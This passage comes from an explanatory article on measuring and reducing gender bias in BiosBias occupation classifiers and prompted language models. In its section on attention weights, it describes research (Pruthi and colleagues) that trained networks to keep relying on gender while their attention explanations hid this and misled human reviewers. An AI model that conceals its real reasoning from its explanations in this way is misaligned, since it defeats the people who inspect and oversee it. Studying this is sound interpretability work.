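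Another of their results avoids that problem. They ran both networks on biographies that still contained "she". The word was absent from the scrubbed text used to train one network, but that network gave it much more attention than the other did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which let a network treat a new word like similar words from its training text. The result suggests that the network had learned to respond to gendered words. It also means that a classifier trained on scrubbed biographies may use gender cues heavily if someone later runs it on unscrubbed ones.

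Still, attention weights are weak evidence of what causes a prediction. They don't show which occupation a word makes more likely, or whether the prediction would change without it. The word "women" may also matter for reasons unrelated to the subject's gender. For example, a physician of either gender might specialise in women's health.

Low attention doesn't prove that a network ignores a word, either. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to distinguish surgeons from physicians in BiosBias. They removed most of the women surgeons and men physicians to make gender more useful for telling the two occupations apart. One network was 96.4 per cent accurate with the gender words and 93.3 per cent accurate without them, so they helped. These words received 50.3 per cent of its attention.

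They then trained the network again with a penalty for attention to gender words. Attention to those words fell to 0.08 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A recurrent network can stay accurate in this way because it passes information between neighbouring words before it calculates attention, so the network's representation of the word after "she" can include the information that "she" was there.

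Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students predictions with the high-attention words highlighted. The students thought that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the original network's predictions and none of the retrained network's, although both networks relied on gender.

Nobody trained the 2019 network to hide anything, so its attention weights may be a reasonable guide to which words to investigate. Showing that the network uses "women" or "husband" as a substitute for "she" would require changing those words in scrubbed biographies and counting how many predictions change. This test is a gender swap with a longer word list, and it has the same difficulty with words like "midwife".

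### Interpreting the two gaps together

The swap gap and the TPR gap are most useful together. In the table below, "near zero" means that the confidence interval excludes any gap large enough to matter, because a real gap can easily go undetected in a small test set. Each conclusion applies to one occupation and only to the words that the researcher swapped.

| Swap gap | TPR gap | What a researcher can conclude |
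|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The classifier recognises women and men about equally often, and the swapped words have little net effect. It may still use other signs of gender, and changes in opposite directions may cancel. |
| Near zero | Clear | The classifier is less accurate for one gender, and the swapped words are probably not the main reason. The cause could be names, other words that signal gender, or different specialisms. |
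| Clear | Near zero | The classifier uses the swapped words, but other differences between women's and men's biographies offset their effect. Some individuals still get a different answer because of their cues. |
| Clear | Clear | The classifier uses the swapped words. If the gaps have the same sign, those words probably explain part of the TPR gap. If the signs differ, something else in the biographies outweighs them. |

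## Changing the training data or the model

A gender swap tests a finished classifier. To find out where a gap came from, a researcher can change one thing, such as the number of male nurses in the training data, then retrain the classifier and see whether the gap grows or shrinks. Most such experiments on BiosBias date from 2019 to 2024 and use models far smaller than current ones. More recently, researchers have mostly tried to remove gender from a model's internal representation, though one 2026 experiment changes the training text.

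### Equal numbers of women and men

If base rates cause the gap, as in the example of surgeons and physicians, it should shrink when the training data contain as many women as men in every occupation. Orgad and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training RoBERTa ten times on each of four versions of the data and measuring the gaps on a balanced test set.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap correlation | Sum of TPR gaps |
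|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 86.1% | 0.76 | 2.39 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 86.1% | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 85.2% | 0.73 | 2.15 |
| Scrubbed | 85.1% | 0.70 | 2.02 |

Discarding biographies until the numbers of women and men matched cut the correlation between an occupation's original share of women and its gender gap by more than half. Based on the squared correlations, that share accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in gaps for the ordinary model, 50 per cent after scrubbing and 10 per cent after balancing the data this way. Imbalance in the training data therefore explains much of the pattern across occupations.

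Balancing the numbers of women and men reduced the average gap, ignoring direction, only from 8.5 to 5.7 points. Some of the remaining gap is noise, since a classifier with no true gaps would still show an average gap of roughly 3 points on a balanced test set of this size. The rest could come from differences in specialism, which balancing the numbers doesn't remove, or from associations that RoBERTa learned from other text before training on the biographies.

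Balancing probably works better than scrubbing because it makes gender less useful for predicting occupation. After scrubbing, a model can still classify more training examples correctly by treating "husband" as evidence against "surgeon". In balanced data, women are as likely as men to have any given occupation, so inferring gender helps the model much less.

The unchanged accuracy is impressive, because the balanced training data had about a quarter fewer biographies. But the test set was also balanced, so gender alone didn't help guess the occupation. On biographies in the original proportions, the ordinary model could still benefit from "she" and "he", and the balanced model might be somewhat less accurate.

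Repeating biographies also equalises the numbers, but it barely helped, probably because RoBERTa memorised the repeated biographies. The training data contain only about 88 women rappers, so each would appear about nine times in every pass, and RoBERTa could learn to recognise those biographies without getting better at recognising other women rappers. A further experiment supports this explanation. Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. This classifier has much less capacity to memorise, and repeating biographies lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.44.

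### Raising women's rate or lowering men's

Balancing can close a gap by raising the lower TPR or by lowering the higher one, and the method of balancing can determine which happens. In the earlier example with three kinds of text, the classifier recognised 80 per cent of male surgeons and 50 per cent of female surgeons, because it labelled ambiguous texts "surgeon" only for men.

Discarding biographies leaves 1,972 surgeons and 18,986 physicians of each gender, so the prior odds of surgeon against physician are about 0.10 for both genders. An ambiguous text, which is five times as typical of surgeons as of physicians, is then no longer enough for the classifier to predict surgeon for either gender, and it recognises 50 per cent of surgeons of each gender. Repeating biographies instead gives 11,301 surgeons and 19,579 physicians of each gender, with odds of 0.58, and the classifier recognises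 80 per cent of surgeons of each gender. Both methods close the gap, but only repetition helps the women surgeons, while discarding levels down by lowering the rate for men without raising it for women.

The RoBERTa results don't suggest levelling down on a large scale, since accuracy held up. But levelling down in a small occupation could have little effect on overall accuracy, so a researcher would need the separate TPRs for women and men to rule it out.

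Weighting the training examples avoids discarding or copying any. In 2024 Eshuijs and colleagues compared four weighting schemes on a classifier that used fixed BERT representations. Without weights, the classifier was 81.0 per cent accurate and had an RMS gap of 16.4 points.

| Weighting | Accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce the weight of the more common gender | 79.3% | 7.9 points |
| Increase the weight of the less common gender | 79.8% | 6.9 points |
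| Equalise the genders, keeping each occupation's total weight | 80.1% | 7.1 points |
| Equalise the genders and the occupations | 72.1% | 6.1 points |

The third scheme weights each biography by:

weight(*g*, *y*) = 1 / [2 × P(*g* | *y*)]

Based on the dataset's counts, each female nurse gets a weight of 0.55 and each male nurse a weight of 5.5. Each gender then contributes half the total weight for nurses, and that total stays the same as before. In the example with three kinds of text, this would give prior odds of 0.34 and a TPR of 80 per cent for both genders.

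The fourth scheme has the smallest gap but lowers accuracy by about nine points. It gives all 28 occupations the same total weight, so one woman rapper counts as much as 392 women professors. The classifier is therefore trained as if rappers were as common as professors, but the test data contain far more professors.

All these methods more than halved the gap on test data with the original proportions of women and men, which suggests that balancing can work with models other than RoBERTa and without a balanced test set.

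### Training on machine-written biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports a 2026 experiment that made the gap larger. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. They then had the model write new biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones, trained it on the new biographies, and repeated this for five rounds.

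The researchers measured the gap by asking the model to choose between the correct occupation and one related alternative, such as nurse or physician. The paper's summary measure of the TPR gaps was 10.3 before any of this training, 13.2 after training on human-written biographies, and 19.4 after the five rounds. Accuracy fell from 80.1 to 77.4 per cent over those rounds. In a second version, each round started from the same model instead of the previous round's model. The gap still reached 17.9, so the increase didn't depend on accumulated training.

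The number of biographies per occupation stayed the same, so something about the machine-written text probably made the gap grow. The model's biographies may have been more stereotyped, or the model may have changed how many were about women. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the data was balanced by occupation but not by gender.

The increase was also uneven. When the researchers gave the model three sample biographies to imitate instead of an opening to continue, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then accuracy had dropped to 71.7 per cent, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement.

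### Retraining only the last layer

A model trained on balanced data might have stopped representing gender, or it might still represent gender but no longer use it. Most of RoBERTa turns a biography into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer uses those numbers to score each occupation. To test which had happened, Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each trained model on the original, unbalanced data and kept the rest fixed.

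| First stage trained on | Ease of extracting gender | Gap correlation after retraining | Sum of TPR gaps after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data | 4.12 | 0.78 | 2.48 |
| Data balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| Data balanced by repeating | 8.52 | 0.81 | 2.59 |
| Scrubbed data | 1.70 | 0.71 | 1.99 |

The first column of figures is the gender probe's compression score.

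Retraining the last layer of the model balanced by discarding raised the correlation from 0.32 back to 0.70. That layer received only the fixed first stage's output, so the output must still have contained information that tracks gender. Balancing had mainly changed how the last layer used that information. The compression score is consistent with this, since it was only slightly lower than the ordinary model's.

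The experiment with a fixed RoBERTa shows that a classifier can make little use of gender even when gender is easy to extract from its representation. The representation could not change, and its extraction score for gender was high, at 10.12. Training only the last layer on data balanced by discarding biographies still cut the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16.

Orgad and colleagues call this kind of improvement superficial. The word fits if another developer takes the first stage of the balanced model and adds a last layer trained on unbalanced data, because most of the gap could return unnoticed. It fits less well if a recruiter uses the balanced classifier unchanged, since its gaps are smaller. The scrubbed model's improvement was smaller but more durable, since its gaps hardly changed when its last layer was retrained.

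### Removing gender from the representation

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, deletes gender information from the representation directly. It needs gender labels for the training data but leaves the biographies as they are, with names and pronouns in place. It works as follows:

1. BERT's representation of each biography, *x*, can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions.
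2. A linear classifier learns to guess gender. It has a list of weights, *w*, and bases its guess on the weighted sum *w* · *x*. The weights define a direction in the space along which women's and men's biographies tend to differ.
3. The method removes each point's position along that direction: *x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)] × *w*. The weighted sum *w* · *x*′ is then zero for everyone, so this gender classifier becomes useless.
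4. Other directions may still reveal gender, so a new linear classifier learns to guess it from *x*′. The method removes that direction too, and repeats the process.
5. Finally, an occupation classifier learns from whatever is left.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single occupation, chosen at random each time. If they had used everyone, the classifier could have guessed gender by distinguishing nurses from surgeons, and removing the direction it used would also have removed information about occupation. Gender could also have remained detectable among nurses even after it was undetectable in the dataset as a whole.

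For BERT, removing 300 directions reduced the RMS gap from 18.4 to 9.5 points and the gap correlation from 0.88 to 0.47, but it also lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. Those directions therefore account for roughly half of the gap, but they can't have encoded only gender, because removing them made occupations harder to recognise. The gap might have narrowed partly because the classifier became worse at recognising men's occupations.

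The bag-of-words result is easier to interpret. The RMS gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points while accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the smaller gap.

Weighting the training examples did better than projection on BERT. The third scheme of Eshuijs and colleagues had a smaller RMS gap, 7.1 points, and an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. The two classifiers were not identical, but the comparison again suggests that changing how useful gender is to a model in training can work better than trying to remove gender information.

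Projection removes only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. In a separate test on individual words, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association from 100 to 49 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85 per cent.

Making the covariance between the representation and gender zero guarantees linear protection. With two genders, this requires removing only one direction, rather than hundreds. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that all methods that make this covariance zero lead to the same predictions if a developer then retrains the last layer without a penalty on large weights. The choice among them therefore matters mainly when the developer uses such a penalty or doesn't retrain the last layer.

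### The cost of hiding gender completely

Newer methods try to hide gender from more powerful classifiers too. They aim to lower accuracy at predicting gender to 54 per cent, the score from always guessing "man". *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that removing the last few points can sharply reduce accuracy at predicting occupation. With one setting of its method, gender could be predicted with 56.8 per cent accuracy and occupation with 68.5 per cent. A stronger setting lowered gender accuracy to 54.0 per cent, but occupation accuracy fell to 54.2 per cent.

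*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports the best recent result. It trains one network to shorten BERT's representation and another to rebuild the original from the shortened version plus the person's gender. Because the second network is given the gender, the shortened version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises the first network for including it. Gender could then be guessed correctly from the shortened version about 56 per cent of the time, and occupation accuracy was about 74 per cent. At the same level of gender accuracy, the previous best method, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), reached about 61 per cent occupation accuracy, even when it used occupation labels.

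Neither of those figures is a TPR gap, and hiding gender completely may create one. If the representation contains no information about gender, the classifier must predict each occupation equally often for women and men, which is demographic parity. But about 5.3 per cent of the men and 1.1 per cent of the women are surgeons. If the classifier labels 3 per cent of each gender as surgeons, it can recognise at most 57 per cent of the male surgeons, but it could recognise all the female surgeons.

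A classifier whose predictions were unrelated to gender would get at least 11 per cent of people wrong, even if every biography stated the occupation outright. To give women the men's mix of occupations, it would have to mislabel about 23 per cent of women, who make up 46 per cent of the dataset.

Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee relies on an idealised assumption, that gender is unrelated to everything worth keeping, and that erasure does not guarantee fairness. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to hide gender within each occupation, which is closer to what equal opportunity requires.

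### Training without gender labels

The methods above require the gender of each person in the training data, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to use. Romanov and colleagues proposed using names instead. Word vectors place similar names near each other, so the vectors reflect gender, race and age without anyone having to label people by these attributes.

One version of the method sorts the names in the training data into clusters. During training, it adds a penalty when the average probability the classifier gives to people's correct occupations differs between clusters. The trained classifier can then predict occupations without using names.

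The penalty lowered the RMS gap only from 17.3 to 16.5 points, and the average TPR from 78.8 to 78.1 per cent. On the training data, though, the RMS gap was 5 points. The classifier had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words in every occupation, so it could reduce the penalty by fitting the particular people in the training data, and most of the improvement did not carry over to others. The small change is therefore weak evidence about how much of the gap comes from associations with names.

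*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) has the same aim and uses data from question-and-answer websites. On Stack Overflow, one of its methods reduced a TPR gap related to display names from 4.5 to 1.5 points, while the score on the main task fell from 69.7 to 68.0. These gaps are not comparable with those on BiosBias.

### What a zero gap can hide

Suppose a classifier recognises 70 per cent of male surgeons and 70 per cent of female surgeons. Half of the women have biographies that read like a typical man's, and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of them but only 50 per cent of the other women. The TPR gap is zero, but a woman's chance of being recognised depends heavily on how closely her biography resembles a typical man's.

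*Social Norm Bias* tests for this pattern with a classifier trained to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, weighting women and men equally within each occupation. The classifier was right 68 per cent of the time. Its estimated probability that a biography is about a woman serves as a femininity score for the text. Its word weights correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine those words are, so the score reflects more than quirks of the dataset.

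For the women in each occupation, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the femininity score and the probability the occupation classifier gave to the correct occupation. A negative value for surgeons would mean that this probability tends to be higher for women surgeons whose texts are more masculine. The researchers then correlated these 28 values with the share of women in each occupation. The result is the norm correlation in the table. A positive value means that masculine texts tend to do better in mostly male occupations and feminine texts in mostly female ones.

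| Classifier | Change | RMS gap | Norm correlation | Using only words irrelevant to the occupation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bag-of-words | Separate cut-offs for women and men | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Averaged word vectors | Separate cut-offs for women and men | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Separate cut-offs for women and men | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Averaged word vectors | Weighted training data | 6.1 points | 0.77 | 0.32 |
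| BERT | Weighted training data | 11 points | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Bag-of-words | Penalty if predictions reveal gender | 14 points | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Separate cut-offs removed the TPR gap but did not change the norm correlation. If a developer lowers the cut-off for women surgeons, more of them pass, but their order stays the same, so those whose texts are closest to the masculine norm are still recognised first. The method also requires the subject's gender whenever someone uses the classifier. The gap of exactly zero suggests that the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same data they used to measure the gap, since a new test set would show some gap by chance alone.

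With the penalty in the last row, a second model learns to predict gender from the occupation predictions during training, and the classifier learns to make that difficult. This penalty produced the lowest norm correlation in the table but the largest RMS gap, so a method that improves one measure may not improve the other much.

Like the gap correlation, the norm correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a high value doesn't show that the effect on individual women is large. For professors, the largest occupation, the correlation between femininity and the classifier's confidence was only about 0.1 with bag-of-words and close to zero with word vectors.

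The femininity score may also pick up differences in specialism. To check this, the researchers recalculated it for each occupation without the words that were unusually common in that occupation, which left about 40 per cent of the vocabulary. The norm correlation stayed fairly high for the two simpler classifiers with separate cut-offs, so specialism probably doesn't fully explain it in those cases. For BERT it fell to about zero, so BERT may have been responding mainly to words that are evidence of the occupation, though the cautious selection could also have removed some genuine signs of gender norms.

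A more direct check would divide the women in each occupation by femininity score and report a TPR for each group. In the invented example, the two rates would be 90 and 50 per cent, which shows the size of the difference as well as its direction.

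## Running the test on large language models

A large language model can attempt the BiosBias task without any training on the dataset. A researcher puts Nancy Lee's biography, without its first sentence, into a prompt, asks for her occupation and compares the reply with the label. The researcher then computes the true positive rates (TPRs) and gaps as before, but the gaps now depend partly on the wording of the question and on the model's training text.

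### Base rates without a training split

For a classifier trained on BiosBias, a researcher can look up the gender ratios in the training data that lead it to treat "she" as evidence against "surgeon". A prompted model may have similar tendencies, but it acquired them in pretraining from a vast amount of other text, for which no table lists these ratios. Balancing the BiosBias training data does not change those tendencies if the model never trains on it.

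Better prompts don't seem to remove these tendencies either. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B for gender stereotypes about occupations. Asking the model to reason step by step gave less biased results overall than other prompts, but its pattern of bias across occupations still had a correlation of at least 0.97 with that of the pretrained model.

Later stages of training can shift the base rates. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a version of the model after each stage. They had four of these versions write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender, and used another model to classify each worker's gender. The stories had a higher share of women than US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The odds that a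 worker was a woman were 3.14 times as high after the last stage as in the pretrained model. At that ratio, if women were 30 per cent of the workers in the pretrained model's stories about an occupation, they would be about 57 per cent after the last stage.

The differences between occupations persisted, so the later training added women without removing the stereotypes. The text in the first of these later stages had only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too few to explain the shift. Researchers therefore can't infer a model's base rates from labour statistics or from word counts in part of its training text.

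These odds come from storytelling and may differ from those that affect classification. A more direct estimate would use biographies with almost no evidence of occupation, such as "She lives in Boston", and measure how the probabilities of "surgeon" and "physician" change when "she" is replaced with "he".

### The question as part of the test

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gives the model a biography and two professions, the true occupation and one fixed alternative, and has it choose the one that best describes the person. The order of the options varies so that a preference for the first one doesn't favour the correct answer.

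*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* gives models all 28 occupations to choose from, rather than two. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 47.1 per cent of the time with 28 options, compared with 83.4 per cent in the study with two. Guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time with 28 options and 50 per cent with two. The two studies also used different biographies and probably different versions of the model, so the number of options may not explain the whole difference.

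The test's result can also depend on how the model's answer is read. The main text of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes comparing the model's scores for the next token, while the appendix describes comparing the probabilities of the full job titles. These methods can disagree because a long title such as "software engineer" has more tokens, and each additional token lowers the title's total probability.

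Changing the instructions can also change the results considerably. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested two Llama models on BiosBias with an ordinary prompt and with three prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 accuracy | Llama 3.1 RMS gap | Llama 3.2 accuracy | Llama 3.2 RMS gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 28.5 | 71.5% | 25.6 |
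| Asks the model to be fair | 73.7% | 28.9 | 70.5% | 30.9 |
| Asks it to identify invalid assumptions first | 76.5% | 25.9 | 70.7% | 30.2 |
| Based on a causal account of bias (DDP) | 77.1% | 30.4 | 54.9% | 29.1 |

The last prompt raised one model's accuracy by about 5 points and lowered the other's by about 17. None of the three prompts reduced the RMS gap for both models. A prompted model's score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a researcher who compares two models with a single prompt may be measuring which model the prompt suits better.

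### One fixed alternative

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Qwen2.5-0.5B's RMS gap on 19,600 human-written biographies rose from 10.3 points to 13.2 after training on human-written text, and to 19.4 after five rounds of training on its own biographies. The individual gaps show how much these figures depend on the alternatives. The paper subtracts the women's rate from the men's, so the signs here are reversed to match the usual TPR gap:

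| True occupation | Alternative | At the start | After human-written text | After five rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pastor | Teacher | −30.3 | −43.8 | −42.3 |
| Professor | Teacher | −23.2 | −21.7 | −31.2 |
| Attorney | Paralegal | +0.1 | −20.5 | −49.0 |
| Nurse | Physician | +3.9 | +8.8 | +42.8 |
| Physician | Nurse | −8.3 | −14.8 | −11.8 |
| Surgeon | Dentist | −3.6 | −4.4 | +0.2 |
| Photographer | Filmmaker | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

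Three occupations (pastor, professor and model) account for 73 per cent of the sum of squares behind the initial RMS gap. In BiosBias, most teachers are women and most pastors are men, so when the options are "pastor" and "teacher", the word "she" favours the wrong answer for a woman pastor. Her biography would probably have been easy to classify if the alternative had been "rapper".

The effect of the alternative is easier to see from the quantity that decides the answer:

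score(*x*) = log P("physician" | *x*, prompt) − log P("nurse" | *x*, prompt)

The model picks "physician" when a biography's score is above zero. Suppose that women's cues lower the score by an amount *d*, and that women's and men's biographies are otherwise alike. The model then misses the women physicians whose scores would have been between 0 and *d* with men's cues. If 20 per cent of physicians fall in that range, the TPR gap is minus 20 points. If the alternative occupation is so implausible that no physicians fall in that range, the gap is zero, even though the cues lower the score by the same amount.

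The gap for surgeons may be small because the only wrong answer available to Qwen2.5-0.5B was "dentist". In the 2019 gender swap, women's cues made the bag-of-words classifier mistake some women surgeons for physicians and professors. Qwen2.5-0.5B could make neither mistake, and "professor" is not the alternative for any of the 28 occupations. Its gap of minus 3.6 points for surgeons therefore doesn't show that it is fairer than the 2019 classifier, whose gap was minus 16.5.

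A general preference for one of the two answers can also hide a gap. After the five rounds, the gap was zero for photographers but 28.7 points in women's favour for filmmakers, whose alternative was "photographer". The model probably called nearly all the photographers "photographer", and many filmmakers too. Similarly, the gap for physicians went from minus 43.7 points in the fourth round to minus 11.8 in the fifth, while the gap for nurses grew from 25.4 to 42.8. This would happen if the model became more likely to answer "physician", since it would then misclassify fewer female physicians and more male nurses.

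The rise from 13.2 to 19.4 was still measured on the same questions before and after, so the choice of alternatives can't explain it alone. But different alternatives could have produced a larger or smaller rise. The paper's tables have no confidence intervals, and the gaps for single occupations vary a lot between rounds. The paper's main claim is that fairness worsens before general ability does. The first round supports this, because the RMS gap rose to 15.8 points while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. By the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1 per cent.

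Testing each occupation against several alternatives, or against all 27 others, would show which gaps depend on how the occupations are paired. With all 28 occupations as options, the model can make the mistakes that matter in a search for surgeons, though a small model will also make many other mistakes.

### Llama 3.1 on a reduced copy

With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1's overall accuracy was about 7 points higher for women (76.4 per cent) than for men (69.2 per cent). This difference could come entirely from women and men in the dataset having different mixes of jobs, so it does not show that the model favours women. The RMS gap across occupations was 28.5 points, about four times as large, so the measured gaps in some occupations must be far larger than 7 points, and those gaps could favour either gender.

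How many of those large gaps are real depends on the size of the test set. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* links to Laboratoire Hubert Curien's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*, a reduced copy of the dataset with 100,000 biographies for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The paper doesn't specify which part the researchers used.

The natural choice would be the 2,000 test biographies. If they have the same proportions as the full dataset, they include about seven rappers, of whom perhaps one is a woman. With only one woman, the TPR for women rappers would be either 0 or 100 per cent. Five other occupations would have only one or two people of the rarer gender. Because chance inflates the RMS gap in small samples, a classifier that recognised 72 per cent of each gender in every occupation would score about 26 points on such a test set. Most of the 28.5-point gap could therefore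 be noise. The women's overall lead would be more certain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 11 points.

If the researchers used the 100,000 training biographies instead, noise alone would produce an RMS gap of only about 4 points, and nearly all of the 28.5 would be real. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the paper's own method, which fixes the values of certain neurons, lowered Llama 3.1's RMS gap to 6.5 points. A gap that small would be very unlikely with 2,000 biographies, unless the altered model correctly classified nearly everyone or almost no one in the rare occupations.

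The number of people counted may also vary between results. For Llama 3.2, the accuracy figures imply that men were 55 per cent of the people counted with the ordinary prompt, but 47 per cent after the change to the neurons. The researchers may have excluded replies that named no occupation on the list. A trained classifier always returns one of the 28 labels, but a language model can refuse, explain or answer "healthcare professional". If such replies are more common for one gender, leaving them out changes the gap. Counting them as misses would be safer, because a recruiter's search would miss those people too.

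### Whether the model has already read the biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the biographies from Common Crawl, which is also a common source of pretraining text. A model may therefore have been trained on Nancy Lee's full page, including the sentence "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" that the researcher removed. It may also have been trained on a later copy of the dataset, although the Hugging Face version gives occupations as numbers. Other training text may mention the person too, so a famous rapper's name can reveal the occupation even if the model was never trained on that biography.

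Exposure to the biographies during pretraining would raise the TPR for people whose biographies the model memorized. It would distort the gender gap in TPR if those people were more often men, for example because more websites had copied their biographies. The split between training and test data does not prevent this, since pretraining could have included both.

Neither *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* nor *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports a check for exposure, so there is no direct evidence that the models they tested had seen the biographies before. Llama 3.1 was right 72.4 per cent of the time, whereas a simple bag-of-words classifier trained by Ravfogel and colleagues reached 78.2 per cent on a different copy of the dataset. This suggests that Llama 3.1 could not recall most of the missing sentences. But a model could remember a minority of the biographies and still have that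 accuracy, and larger models generally memorise more.

A researcher could check in several ways:

- Give the model the rest of a biography and ask for the missing first sentence. Details that the remaining text doesn't contain, such as an unusual job title, would suggest memory.
- Collect new biographies with the same template from pages written after the model's training ended, and compare the TPRs. The new pages should resemble the old ones in occupation, gender and length.
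- Replace each full name with another that suggests the same gender. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the model had recognised the people.
- Search the pretraining text directly, if the developer has published it.

### Frontier models and scrubbed prompts

There seem to be no published BiosBias results for current frontier models. The 2026 studies use small open models of up to 9 billion parameters, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* acknowledges that frontier models may respond differently to machine-written training text. A more capable model will not necessarily have smaller gaps. It may rely less on "she" because it understands the rest of the text better, but it may also be better at inferring gender from a scrubbed biography.

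There also seems to be no study that prompts a language model with scrubbed biographies and reports the TPR gap for each occupation. An and colleagues came close in 2025, but they put new first names into the scrubbed texts. A researcher using the Hugging Face copy would have to remove the explicit gender cues first, but running the test on the original texts as well would take little extra work. The difference between the two sets of gaps would show how much those cues contribute to the gaps.

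### From a benchmark score to a hiring tool

An employer choosing between language models might pick the one with the smallest gap on BiosBias. This would make sense only if models that do well on the benchmark also do well in use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for other measures of gender and occupation.

Their standard benchmark gives a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. They used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. For more realistic uses, they had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. They summarised each task in three ways, where *p* is the probability of a male, female, stereotypical or anti-stereotypical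 result and the average runs over occupations:

neutrality = average of |*p*(male) − *p*(female)|

skew = average of [*p*(male) − *p*(female)]

stereotype = average of [*p*(stereotypical) − *p*(anti-stereotypical)]

A model that made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man would score 1 on neutrality and stereotype, the worst possible result, but a perfect 0 on skew. The researchers then ranked seven models by the benchmark and by each realistic use. The rank correlations were:

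| Realistic use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. The model that was least biased on the benchmark was not the least biased in the realistic use in any of the nine comparisons. Results in one realistic use also hardly predicted results in another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across nine models. A more realistic test is therefore not automatically a good guide to a different use.

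With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also old, and the researchers didn't test BiosBias or hiring. BiosBias might predict bias in a hiring tool better, because classifying real biographies that each have a correct answer is closer to recruitment than completing "accountant is". But nobody appears to have shown that it does, and the 2025 results give little reason to assume it.

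A hiring tool also performs a different task from an occupation classifier. It may compare a résumé with a vacancy, score the applicant and write a summary for a recruiter. A model could identify women and men surgeons equally well and still give the women lower scores. It could also fail to identify women surgeons on BiosBias but treat them fairly once a résumé states their occupation. Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it. For an employer, that means testing the tool with its own prompt, real vacancies and résumés like those it receives.

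*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this by asking ChatGPT direct questions about candidates and changing only the name on each résumé. Like a gender swap, this design can't detect a tool that undervalues the way many women describe their work. Comparing real women and men with similar qualifications could reveal that problem if the employer has a trustworthy measure of who is qualified.
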